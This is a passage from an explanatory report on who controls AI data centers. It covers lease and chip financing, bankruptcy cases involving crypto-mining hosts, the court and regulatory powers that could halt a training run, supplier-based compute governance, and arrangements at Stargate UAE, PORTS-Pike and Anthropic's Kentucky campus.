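Google can become the tenant if Fluidstack fails, but published accounts describe no right for Broadcom to take Anthropic's place as lessee. The formula assumes that the owner sells the chips. The buyer could leave the chips in the same hall and rent them out if the data center's landlord agreed. But Andrew Giudici, an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, pointed out that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Google, which designs TPUs, would be the most natural buyer.

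Anthropic can put off such a default by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, to cover eligible quarterly lease payments. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, so $1 billion of notes would buy about $1.18 billion of shares. Anthropic could therefore keep its chips through a cash shortage, but the interest would be expensive for its shareholders, and a conversion would also dilute their stakes.

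### What changes in bankruptcy

When a US company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay immediately bars creditors from seizing its property, evicting it or ending its contracts to collect old debts, unless a judge allows it. A clause that ends a contract because one party has gone bankrupt is generally unenforceable. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy before CoreWeave had ended their contract, CoreWeave would probably have to keep the servers running and collect payment for new use, while its claim for earlier unpaid bills would be handled with those of other creditors.

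The automatic stay in bankruptcy normally protects only the company that filed, so a filing by Fluidstack wouldn't excuse Google from its own promises. It could delay Google's takeover of the lease, however, because the lease would be part of Fluidstack's bankruptcy estate. Google and the landlord would probably need the judge's permission for the transfer, even though their agreement treats it as signed after 15 days.

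In a reorganization, the bankrupt company also chooses which unfinished contracts and leases to keep. To keep one, it must pay what it owes or show that it soon will, and convince the judge that it can perform in the future. If it rejects one, that counts as a breach, and the other party is left with a claim for damages that may be paid at a few cents on the dollar.

A bankrupt tenant normally has 120 days to decide whether to keep or give up a commercial property lease. A judge can add 90 days, and any longer extension needs the landlord's consent. The tenant must generally keep paying rent while it decides. For most other contracts, including those for computing power, it can wait until the court approves its reorganization plan, unless the judge sets an earlier date.

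If the tenant rejects its lease, the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to the larger of one year's rent or 15 percent of the rent for the remaining term, up to three years' worth. An Ellendale lease brings in about $267 million a year. With ten years left, the tenant would have owed about $2.7 billion, but the landlord could claim only some $400 million, plus any overdue rent. A solvent guarantor generally can't use that limit, which helps explain why lenders want Google as Fluidstack's guarantor.

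A tenant is in a stronger position when its landlord goes bankrupt. If the Abilene venture rejected Oracle's lease, Oracle could stay for the rest of the term and deduct from its rent the cost of services the venture stopped providing. But the venture would no longer have to maintain anything. That would matter less at Abilene, where Oracle apparently runs most of the plant, than at Ellendale, where the landlord maintains the cooling.

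The right to stay covers leases of real property. OpenAI rents a service, not a building, so it wouldn't have that right if its compute supplier went bankrupt. CoreWeave or Oracle could reject its contract, take back the machines and leave OpenAI with a claim for money. The same limit may exclude a customer that keeps its own chips in someone else's hall.

### Core Scientific and Celsius

Core Scientific, which runs data centers for bitcoin mining, provided space and electricity for more than 37,000 machines owned by Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender. Celsius filed for bankruptcy in New York in July 2022, during a period of high electricity prices and a low bitcoin price.

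Core believed that its contract with Celsius let it pass on the rise in power prices, but Celsius refused to pay the increase. In September 2022 Celsius asked the bankruptcy court to hold Core in contempt, accusing it of violating the automatic stay by adding charges, delaying the installation of machines and threatening to end the contract. Core replied that it was losing money every day because Celsius wouldn't pay its bills, but the stay in effect kept Core from dropping Celsius as a customer.

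Core itself filed for bankruptcy in Texas on 21 December 2022, before the New York court had settled the dispute. Bankruptcy gave it the right to reject contracts. Core told the Texas court that Celsius owed it about $7.8 million and that it could use the space more profitably. At a hearing in early January 2023, Celsius stopped opposing the rejection and the judge allowed it. Core then turned the machines off.

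The shutdown therefore depended on Core's own bankruptcy and Celsius' agreement. No court ruled that Core could have cut the power earlier because of the unpaid bills. Later in 2023 the companies settled their remaining claims, and Celsius bought one of Core's unfinished sites in Texas.

### Whinstone and Rhodium

Rhodium mined bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, in buildings owned by Whinstone, a subsidiary of the mining company Riot Platforms. Whinstone sued Rhodium in May 2023 for more than $26 million in unpaid fees. Rhodium argued that Whinstone owed it money too, partly for electricity that Whinstone had sold back to the grid.

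In November 2023 Whinstone declared the contracts terminated, alleging that Rhodium had breached them. According to Rhodium, Whinstone also cut the power and removed Rhodium's staff from the site. Whinstone was relying on its own reading of the contracts, without a court ruling that they were over. Rhodium sought emergency relief and apparently won a temporary order restoring its power. Rhodium's machines were running at Rockdale again when it filed for bankruptcy in August 2024.

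Rhodium then asked the bankruptcy court in Houston to let it keep the contracts. A bankrupt company can't revive a contract that ended before it filed, so the court had to examine whether Whinstone's termination had been valid. In April 2025, before the court had made a final ruling on whether the cutoff was lawful, Riot agreed to buy Rhodium's property and its 125 megawatts of power capacity at Rockdale for $185 million. The price suggests that Whinstone's position was less secure than its termination notice had implied.

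### From mining machines to AI chips

Both disputes are good evidence of how much a host can do before a judge becomes involved. Whinstone could stop Rhodium's machines immediately, and whoever controlled the power at an AI campus could stop a customer's chips just as quickly. The same bankruptcy rules would also apply. Core got permission to reject Celsius' contracts only about two weeks after its own bankruptcy filing.

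The closest match to Celsius is a customer with chips in one of Fluidstack's halls. CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale expressly denies its colocation customers a leasehold interest, and Fluidstack's customers may have no better claim to stay. Google's 12-month offer gives some of them protection that Celsius didn't have. Oracle is much better protected at Abilene because it leases whole buildings.

A sudden shutdown also harms an AI company more than a bitcoin miner. A miner loses roughly the coins it would have mined, which a court can calculate fairly easily. OpenAI could lose users or months of progress on a model, so a judge would have more reason to order the power restored while the companies argued about the debt. OpenAI would also have more trouble finding replacement space than most miners do.

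AI landlords have less to gain from cutting off a customer when lenders and guarantors are ready to keep paying the rent. But high prices for computing power could tempt landlords to drop a customer on an old, cheap contract, much as Core wanted Celsius' space for something more profitable. Core has since moved into AI and now rents much of its space to CoreWeave.

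## Courts, regulators and governments: which party an order reaches

Courts, local inspectors, federal departments and the European Commission can all interfere with an AI campus, but most of their powers reach only some of the companies there. For example, an air permit binds whoever runs the generators, and an export rule binds whoever ships or receives the chips. Congress has not passed a law that expressly lets an agency stop a training run because the model is dangerous. An official who wanted to stop one would have to persuade a judge or use a power that lawmakers created for another purpose.

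### Court orders

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal injunction binds the parties to a lawsuit and their employees and agents. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and is in "active concert or participation" with them. If a publisher sued OpenAI for training a model on stolen books and won an injunction, OpenAI would have to stop the training. A temporary order that a judge issues without first notifying the other side normally expires after 14 days.

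It is less certain that such an injunction would bind Oracle. In 2015 a federal judge in New York held that Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, had to stop serving a copycat of the music site Grooveshark. The record companies had not sued Cloudflare, but it knew about the order against the site and was still providing its service. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to bind the website Ripoff Report to an injunction against people who had posted defamatory claims there, because it did not consider leaving the posts up to be active help. Oracle looks more like Cloudflare, because it keeps the servers running for OpenAI, but applying the rule to a training run on rented chips would be new.

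A court can also order an outsider to help. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two phones. The Court found that the company was closely enough connected to the matter, that helping was a small burden, and that the FBI could not have done the work alone. Switching off a customer's chips is a much heavier burden, and a judge would be unlikely to find it necessary while OpenAI could cancel the job itself.

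### Building and environmental permits

An environmental regulator's order usually reaches the company that holds the permit. At Project Jupiter, that is Yucca, which applied for the air permit for the campus's generators. If the state ordered Yucca to shut them down, Oracle's servers there would lose power even though Oracle had broken no rule. At Abilene, a similar order would stop only the gas plant.

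These cases usually take months. Shelby County's health department gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines in Memphis in July 2025, about a year after the company started running turbines there, and the servers ran in the meantime. When pollution seriously endangers people's health, the federal Clean Air Act's emergency power lets the Environmental Protection Agency go to court at once or issue its own order for up to 60 days.

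A city can act faster if a building is unsafe. The International Building Code, on which Texas cities base their rules, lets a building official have the electricity disconnected in an emergency to remove an immediate danger to life or property. That could stop a whole data center within hours. The official needs a physical hazard such as fire, so a dangerous model in a safe building would not be grounds to act. A stop-work order would delay an unfinished building but would not affect those already running.

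### Export controls and emergency powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American chips abroad. Its rules cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. They don't let BIS turn off chips in Texas. A foreign campus that lost its licence could normally keep running the chips it had received lawfully, but it would struggle to get more or replace those that failed.

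The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules quickly because they are exempt from the public consultation that most federal rules require. It did so in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and again in July for the United Arab Emirates. Its written rules also require a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

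The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. If a sanctioned Chinese company rented servers at Abilene, an order under the act could require Oracle to cut it off the same day. Using the act against OpenAI would be harder to justify. The government could argue that MGX, an Emirati fund, gained an interest in OpenAI's property by investing in the company, but that reading is untested.

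The act also exempts information and informational materials. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to bar American companies from hosting the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, but two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because of that exemption. An AI developer would probably argue that a chatbot's answers are also information.

The Defense Production Act is better suited to compelling work than to stopping it. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract for national defense and put it ahead of other customers' orders. If the government claimed 100,000 of Oracle's chips this way, OpenAI might lose them without having done anything wrong. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, to obtain Claude without the limits the company had set on military use. No one has tested whether the act allows an outright ban on training, and most of it lapses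 unless Congress renews it every few years.

A president would need clear authority from Congress to seize a campus. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. Even if a court ruled that quickly against the seizure of a campus, the interruption could ruin a training schedule.

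### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name, wherever that company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require providers to reduce serious risks, and have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

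OpenAI could comply with a withdrawal order from the European Commission by blocking European customers, and could keep serving Americans from the same servers in Texas. The Commission has no comparable power over Crusoe, or over Oracle as a supplier of chips.

The Commission probably couldn't stop a training run. The act doesn't apply to research and development on a model before it reaches the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further training of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. If OpenAI were still training a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission might argue that the company had to pause the training to reduce a serious risk. It has not tested this argument in court.

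| Power | Whom it binds | How quickly it can act | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court injunction | The parties and those who knowingly help them | Within a day, temporarily | A run, a product or a building, depending on the case |
| Air permit | The company that runs the generators | Months, or days in an emergency | On-site power |
| Building code | The building's owner and occupants | Hours in an emergency | A building |
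| Export controls | Companies that ship or receive chips | The day a rule takes effect | New chips for a foreign campus |
| Emergency economic powers | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with the foreign target | The same day | Service to a customer |
| Defense Production Act | The company that receives the order | Days | Service to customers that the government displaces |
| EU AI Act | The model's provider | Probably months | The model's sale in the EU |

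### One order, four recipients

Suppose a judge wants to stop a single training run at Abilene, where servers in the same halls are also answering requests from ChatGPT users. The judge could try to address the order to OpenAI, Oracle, the facility operator or AEP Texas.

| Recipient | What it could do | What else would stop | What might excuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cancel the job and keep a checkpoint | Nothing | It may stop its own work at any time, but would probably still owe its fees |
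| Oracle | Shut down or disconnect servers | Any other work on those servers | A clause on legal orders like the one in CoreWeave's contract |
| Facility operator | Cut power or cooling to a hall or building | Everything in that hall or building | A clause in the lease or operating agreement about complying with the law |
| AEP Texas | Open the breaker on its line | The whole campus, apart from what the gas plant could carry | The terms of service that its regulator approves |

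OpenAI is the best recipient of the order because it knows which servers the training run is using. An order to OpenAI would also apply whichever company's servers it used. If the judge addressed only Oracle, OpenAI could restart the run from a checkpoint on CoreWeave's machines without violating the letter of the order. If the judge wanted the partly trained model deleted, OpenAI would have to delete it, since Oracle may not know where all the copies are.

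OpenAI would probably have to keep paying Oracle, because even force majeure clauses that cover government restrictions commonly leave the duty to pay in place. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that the order was beyond its control if its own use of stolen data had caused it.

The wording of an order matters more if the order goes to a supplier. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service to comply with a legal order only if the order expressly requires suspension. An order to "prevent further training of the model" might not be enough, because CoreWeave can't see which jobs are training the model. If a judge later held that CoreWeave was in active concert with OpenAI, CoreWeave could face contempt for keeping the servers on and a breach-of-contract claim for turning them off. A careful supplier would ask the judge to name the servers and state that the supplier must suspend them.

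Oracle is probably also the facility operator at Abilene, so a judge would gain little by addressing an order to it in that role. At Ellendale, an order to the facility operator would go to CoreWeave's landlord, which could shut down a data hall but not an individual computing job. The landlord has also promised not to reduce the power it owes CoreWeave.

An order to AEP Texas, the utility, would be the bluntest option, and the company would almost certainly ask the judge to order someone else instead. Such an order would make sense as a last resort if OpenAI and Oracle both defied the court.

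An order under one of the two federal emergency laws would make the contracts matter less, because both laws protect a company from its customers' claims if it complies. Under the Defense Production Act, that protection lasts even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that received an ordinary court order would depend more on its contract for protection.

### The case for regulating through suppliers

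A regulator could also give compute suppliers standing duties rather than wait for an emergency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that suppliers protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases enforce the rules by limiting access. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspected money laundering.

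The argument is that few companies can supply a frontier training run, so a regulator could watch those suppliers and, through them, every developer that rents enough chips to matter. The rules would apply only above a certain level of use, leaving smaller customers alone. Heim and colleagues also consider this more precise than export controls, because a supplier can cut off one customer and restore the service later, while a government can't easily recall a chip after it has shipped.

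Suppliers could estimate the computing a job has used from the usage figures they already collect:

computing used = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

A GB200 chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a format common for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would do 10^20 operations a second. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold this cluster would pass in about 28 hours. A supplier could notice that in time to tell a regulator.

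Suppliers can probably also distinguish large-scale training from serving users. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to a customer's code and data, suppliers can't see what data it is training on or whether it has run a required safety test. A supplier could therefore help enforce a limit on the size of training runs but could do little to enforce a ban on training with certain data. A customer might also disguise its work as something else. The paper suggests that "confidential computing", which protects data from the supplier while a program runs, might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their code or data, though this still needs research.

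It isn't always clear which company should bear the duties. Heim and colleagues focus on the companies that "own and operate data centers", but at Abilene the venture owns the buildings while Oracle owns the servers and apparently runs most of the plant. Oracle is the natural choice because it has the contract with OpenAI and can measure how the chips are working. A rule aimed at the data center's owner would apply to a property company that has no technicians and can't monitor the servers. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack manages the halls and Google supplies chips for Anthropic, so a regulator might need records from both. The paper also covers companies that supply their own computing, such as Meta, but a company is poorly placed to act as a check on its own training.

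Customers can also move their work. OpenAI could split its work between Oracle and CoreWeave, and a regulator would have to combine both companies' reports to see all of it. A single large training run is harder to move because only a few sites could take it, but a purely national system would fail if those sites were in a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore think several countries would have to adopt the scheme together, although they leave the legal details open.

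In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI have moved away from letting suppliers enforce safety rules, so a supplier may need a binding order or a new law before it can do so.

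Congress passed a law of that kind for TikTok in 2024. It barred app stores from distributing the app and companies from hosting it in the United States while its Chinese parent controlled it. Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, faced penalties of $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and the service went offline the next evening. It returned within a day because Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law. The episode is good evidence that a law aimed at suppliers can stop a service almost immediately, but it also suggests that such a law depends heavily on the president's willingness to enforce it.

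### How many foreign data centers have American operators?

How far such rules reach abroad depends partly on who runs the data centers. Under international law, a government can claim authority over what happens in its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. An American company with a data center in Brazil may therefore have to obey both governments.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often this happens. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries other than the United States, mainly with an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion in total, and recorded each operator's nationality where possible.

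They weighted the projects by investment because few publish their computing capacity. A $10 billion campus therefore counts a hundred times as much as a $100 million one. This makes a large difference:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
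| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The researchers then combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On that basis, the US government could claim some authority over about 76 percent of the world's capacity, and about 80 percent of AI data center capacity.

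The 36 percent of investment with no known operator is the largest source of uncertainty. If American companies ran all of it, the 76 percent would become 93 percent. If they ran about three-quarters of it, as they do where the operator is known, the figure would be 88 or 89 percent. China publishes little about its data centers, so some Chinese projects are missing. Including them would lower the percentage, because American companies run few of them. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since land and labour cost more in some countries.

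Some of the study's choices make its result harder to interpret. The standard search question was about "sovereign compute projects", so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centers. The study counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there, although the two can have different powers and nationalities. Its estimate that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment also seems to include Chinese companies in China. Without them, the figure would be about 49 percent.

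A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, as Richardson and colleagues point out. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to run the infrastructure. An American judge could order Oracle to switch off its servers in another country, and Oracle could do so remotely. If the host government ordered Oracle to keep them on, Oracle would have to disobey one of the two orders. The host government could send police to the building, and the American government could fine the parent company.

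### Stargate UAE

The review ended in late 2024, too early to include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names the Emirati AI company G42 as leader of the consortium behind the campus. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build Stargate UAE and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

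| Part of the chain | Company | Governments with the most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42 or another Emirati company (inferred) | UAE |
| Chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Running the servers | Oracle and OpenAI | United States by nationality, UAE by location |
| Models | OpenAI | United States, the UAE, and the EU for models sold there |

The UAE could have the campus's power cut or keep Oracle's technicians out. The United States could stop new chips from arriving, or order Oracle and OpenAI to end their work at the campus. G42 could resist an American order more easily than Oracle could, but it depends on American suppliers for nearly all its advanced chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, so a dispute with the company would quickly become one with the Emirati government.

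Until July 2026, companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft needed a licence to bring chips to their planned UAE data centers, and getting one could take months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. BIS then moved the UAE into a group of close US partners. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle.

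The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, while the one for the American companies has no end date. BIS wrote that the two Emirati companies would have to apply again if they had not become US companies by then. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts don't know what becoming a US company would require. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake.

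The binding text is stricter than the explanation BIS published with it. The exemption expires automatically unless BIS gives notice, and the text doesn't mention becoming a US company. G42 could therefore move its headquarters to Delaware and still lose the exemption if BIS did nothing. If G42 applied again, the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, and BIS would have another five to tell G42 the result. To be sure of an answer by 6 April, G42 would have to apply by about 2 March.

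People familiar with the talks told the Hindustan Times that G42 intended to become a US company with mostly American owners. But June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the present arrangement. Becoming American would make it harder for G42 to sell to governments that want computing power beyond the reach of US law, because American warrants can cover data that US companies hold abroad.

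Stargate UAE could probably keep receiving chips without a licence even if G42 lost its exemption. The rule in the Federal Register requires the final recipient and every end user to be on the approved list, but the buyer doesn't have to be. If Oracle received the chips and only OpenAI used them, the shipment would qualify. If G42 used some of them too, the exporter would need a licence. Oracle would also need one to hand its servers over to G42 later. The need for a licence may therefore depend more on how G42 and its American partners divide the machines than on who paid for them.

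El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* says the first phase, of 200 megawatts, was nearly finished, and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work had never stopped. The rest is less certain, since Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the whole campus because of the Iran war.

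Iran had no authority over any of these companies, but in March 2026 two Amazon data centers in the UAE were hit. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the affected zones.

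## Other ownership arrangements: direct leases, leased chips and owned campuses

At Abilene, OpenAI rents its servers from Oracle, and Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe and its partners. AI companies have begun to shorten this chain. OpenAI has leased a planned campus in Ohio directly from its developer, and it is planning one in Georgia that it would apparently own. Anthropic will lease a campus in Kentucky from one company and probably the chips inside it from another. In Memphis, SpaceX owns the Colossus sites and rents capacity to Anthropic. Colossus is running, while the Ohio, Georgia and Kentucky campuses are still planned or under construction.

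| Campus | Land and power | Buildings | Chips | Who runs the plant | Who could end the AI company's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Lancium; AEP Texas | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary | Oracle | Probably Oracle for the most part | Oracle |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio (planned) | Private land and Energy Department land; AEP's lines and new power plants | SB Energy | Unclear; Nvidia supplies them | SB Energy | SB Energy, and any lender or lessor behind the chips |
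| Hawesville, Kentucky (under construction) | TeraWulf; Big Rivers and Kenergy | TeraWulf | Probably a leasing company | TeraWulf | TeraWulf, the utilities and the chips' owner |
| Project Camellia, Georgia (planned) | Apparently OpenAI; utility unclear | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | The utility, and any lenders |
| Colossus, Tennessee | SpaceX; local utility and gas turbines | SpaceX | SpaceX, as far as is known | SpaceX | SpaceX |

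### OpenAI's lease from SB Energy

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease at PORTS-Pike, a campus planned around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt data center in which OpenAI will use 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. OpenAI's equipment there would be nearly ten times what Abilene's eight buildings hold.

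The partners expect the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and plan to keep building until 2032. The rest depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and new power plants. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, so it would owe no rent on a building that SB Energy never completes.

When OpenAI leases directly from SB Energy, it takes the role of tenant that Oracle has at Abilene. SB Energy would owe its promises about access, power and cooling directly to OpenAI's side, with no cloud company between them that could suspend service. If SB Energy went bankrupt and rejected the lease, the tenant could stay in the buildings, a right that OpenAI probably lacks at Abilene. The tenant will be an OpenAI affiliate, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*, so SB Energy may have no claim against OpenAI itself unless OpenAI has guaranteed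 the rent.

OpenAI is also moving into design. Its earlier partnership with SB Energy combines OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's construction and energy work, according to SoftBank's lawyers, Morrison Foerster (2026). At PORTS-Pike, OpenAI will help Nvidia design and test the installation. OpenAI will presumably also run the server management system there, so no supplier would be able to switch off its machines remotely, the way Oracle can at Abilene.

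Ownership of the chips is less clear. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI hardware, but it could sell the chips to OpenAI, lease them or sell them to a finance company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the site will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. At Abilene, Oracle raised the money for the chips. Without Oracle, OpenAI would need to borrow or lease on a very large scale, and a lender or lessor could claim the chips if OpenAI stopped paying.

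Nvidia's exclusivity also limits which chips OpenAI can install. OpenAI uses AMD's chips elsewhere, including 457 megawatts of capacity that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply and operate, according to Baxtel. Under the current deal, OpenAI couldn't move those chips to Ohio even if Nvidia raised its prices.

SB Energy will have a great deal of physical control because it will own and operate the data center and plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes this as a new way to build, in which one project develops the power plants, lines and data center together instead of waiting for the grid to expand. The disadvantage for OpenAI is that one company's mistakes could delay all three. SB Energy began as a renewable energy developer in 2019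 and entered the data center business only in 2025, when it bought the construction and operations firm Studio 151, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*.

The new power plants will connect to the grid, which should make the campus less vulnerable to a breakdown at any one of them. SB Energy also couldn't black out the campus just by stopping its own generators, although its staff would presumably operate the switches inside the site. The first 800 megawatts will depend largely on the utility AEP's existing lines.

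SB Energy is developing private land and land that the US Department of Energy controls. As landlord, the department would normally have only the rights in its agreement with SB Energy while that agreement lasted, but a federal agency might have insisted on wider rights to inspect the site or take it back than a landowner like Lancium could get.

### SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia as investors

SoftBank controls SB Energy and is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so it has a financial stake in both the landlord and the tenant. If OpenAI fell behind on its rent, evicting it might protect SB Energy's income but could reduce the value of SoftBank's OpenAI shares by far more. SoftBank would therefore probably want to give OpenAI more time to pay.

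SoftBank might not get its way. SB Energy has filed to sell shares to the public, and its new shareholders and lenders would care more about the rent than about SoftBank's investment in the tenant. The arrangement could also work against OpenAI, because SoftBank could use the landlord to put pressure on OpenAI's managers in a dispute. A properly written lease would leave SB Energy little room to do that as long as OpenAI paid its rent.

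SoftBank's two investments could fail together. If OpenAI ran out of money, SoftBank would lose both the rent and the value of its shares, just when SB Energy needed its parent's help.

OpenAI also has a stake in its landlord, SB Energy. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the company, and OpenAI signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease (OpenAI, 2026) for a site in Milam County, Texas. In return for becoming the main tenant there, OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that the warrants were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June and that SB Energy treats them as a discount on OpenAI's rent. They give OpenAI a reason to want its landlord to do well but, as far as is known, no say in how SB Energy runs the plant.

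SB Energy warns investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE, which says the company is building three campuses for OpenAI. But the prospectus passage that Renaissance Capital reproduces names SoftBank as the customer at one of them, Cosmos. Even if OpenAI is the customer at only two campuses, SB Energy could hardly afford to evict it.

Nvidia protects SB Energy against losing OpenAI as a tenant. If OpenAI gave up the lease and no other tenant appeared, SB Energy might have to sell the site. Nvidia would then reportedly pay the difference between the guaranteed value and the sale price, up to $105 billion. The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts, so the cap is about $24.7 billion per gigawatt.

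Nvidia can choose whether to extend its guarantee to another 3.78 gigawatts. If it doesn't, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reports. At the same rate, that company would have to guarantee about $93 billion. Very few companies could do so, which gives Nvidia considerable influence over whether the second half of the campus is built and on what terms. OpenAI will depend on Nvidia's credit instead of Oracle's.

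Google can take over the leases at Fluidstack's sites, but Nvidia's guarantee doesn't necessarily give it the same right. The Energy Mag writes that Nvidia "has secured" the land, power and buildings for its equipment, but this may only mean that Nvidia made the financing possible. What happens to OpenAI's machines after a default would depend on the unpublished agreements between the three companies.

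Part of the lease may also be easier to end than the whole. SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment* reports 17 separate lease agreements for about 8 gigawatts, an average of about 470 megawatts each. OpenAI could therefore lose one part of the campus and keep the rest, unless the leases contain a cross-default clause, which makes a breach of one a breach of all.

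### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's prospectus calls its plan to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft "Anthropic Direct". Partners provide the property, electricity and data center operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News. A Reuters report on the earlier draft, carried by CNA, describes a move from using only cloud services to dedicated data centers and directly leased chips.

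Anthropic has been looking for several kinds of landlord. In August 2026, the Australian asset manager Macquarie announced Theseus Infrastructure, a new company that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Funds managed by Macquarie will own it together with GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo. None of these owners sells a competing AI model.

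The chips have separate owners, such as the debt-financed company that leases Google's TPUs to Anthropic. Forkast puts the debt of all such companies at $71 billion, in deals that Apollo and Blackstone arranged. Anthropic's relationship with the chip owner is mostly financial, because the owner is interested in the lease payments and has no cloud business that might need the chips.

A chip lease also gives Anthropic firmer access than it has at Colossus. Tom's Hardware says the Broadcom-linked leases last five years, and Reuters reports that neither side may cancel them unless there is a default. A chip owner therefore can't take the machines back just because prices have risen or another customer has offered more, and Anthropic can't return them early, even if a better chip comes out or it stops training.

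Anthropic could leave Google's cloud and still depend on Google for chips and credit. Google designs the TPUs, and in June 2026 Anthropic was discussing whether Google might guarantee its data center leases, according to PWS's *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*.

### The Kentucky campus

The best-documented example is in Hawesville, Kentucky, where Anthropic will take a 20-year lease on a data center at the site of a closed aluminum smelter. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* reports that TeraWulf expects to own, develop and operate the campus. The lease is worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year on average. The first capacity is due to start in the second half of 2027, and all 401 megawatts are due to be running in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

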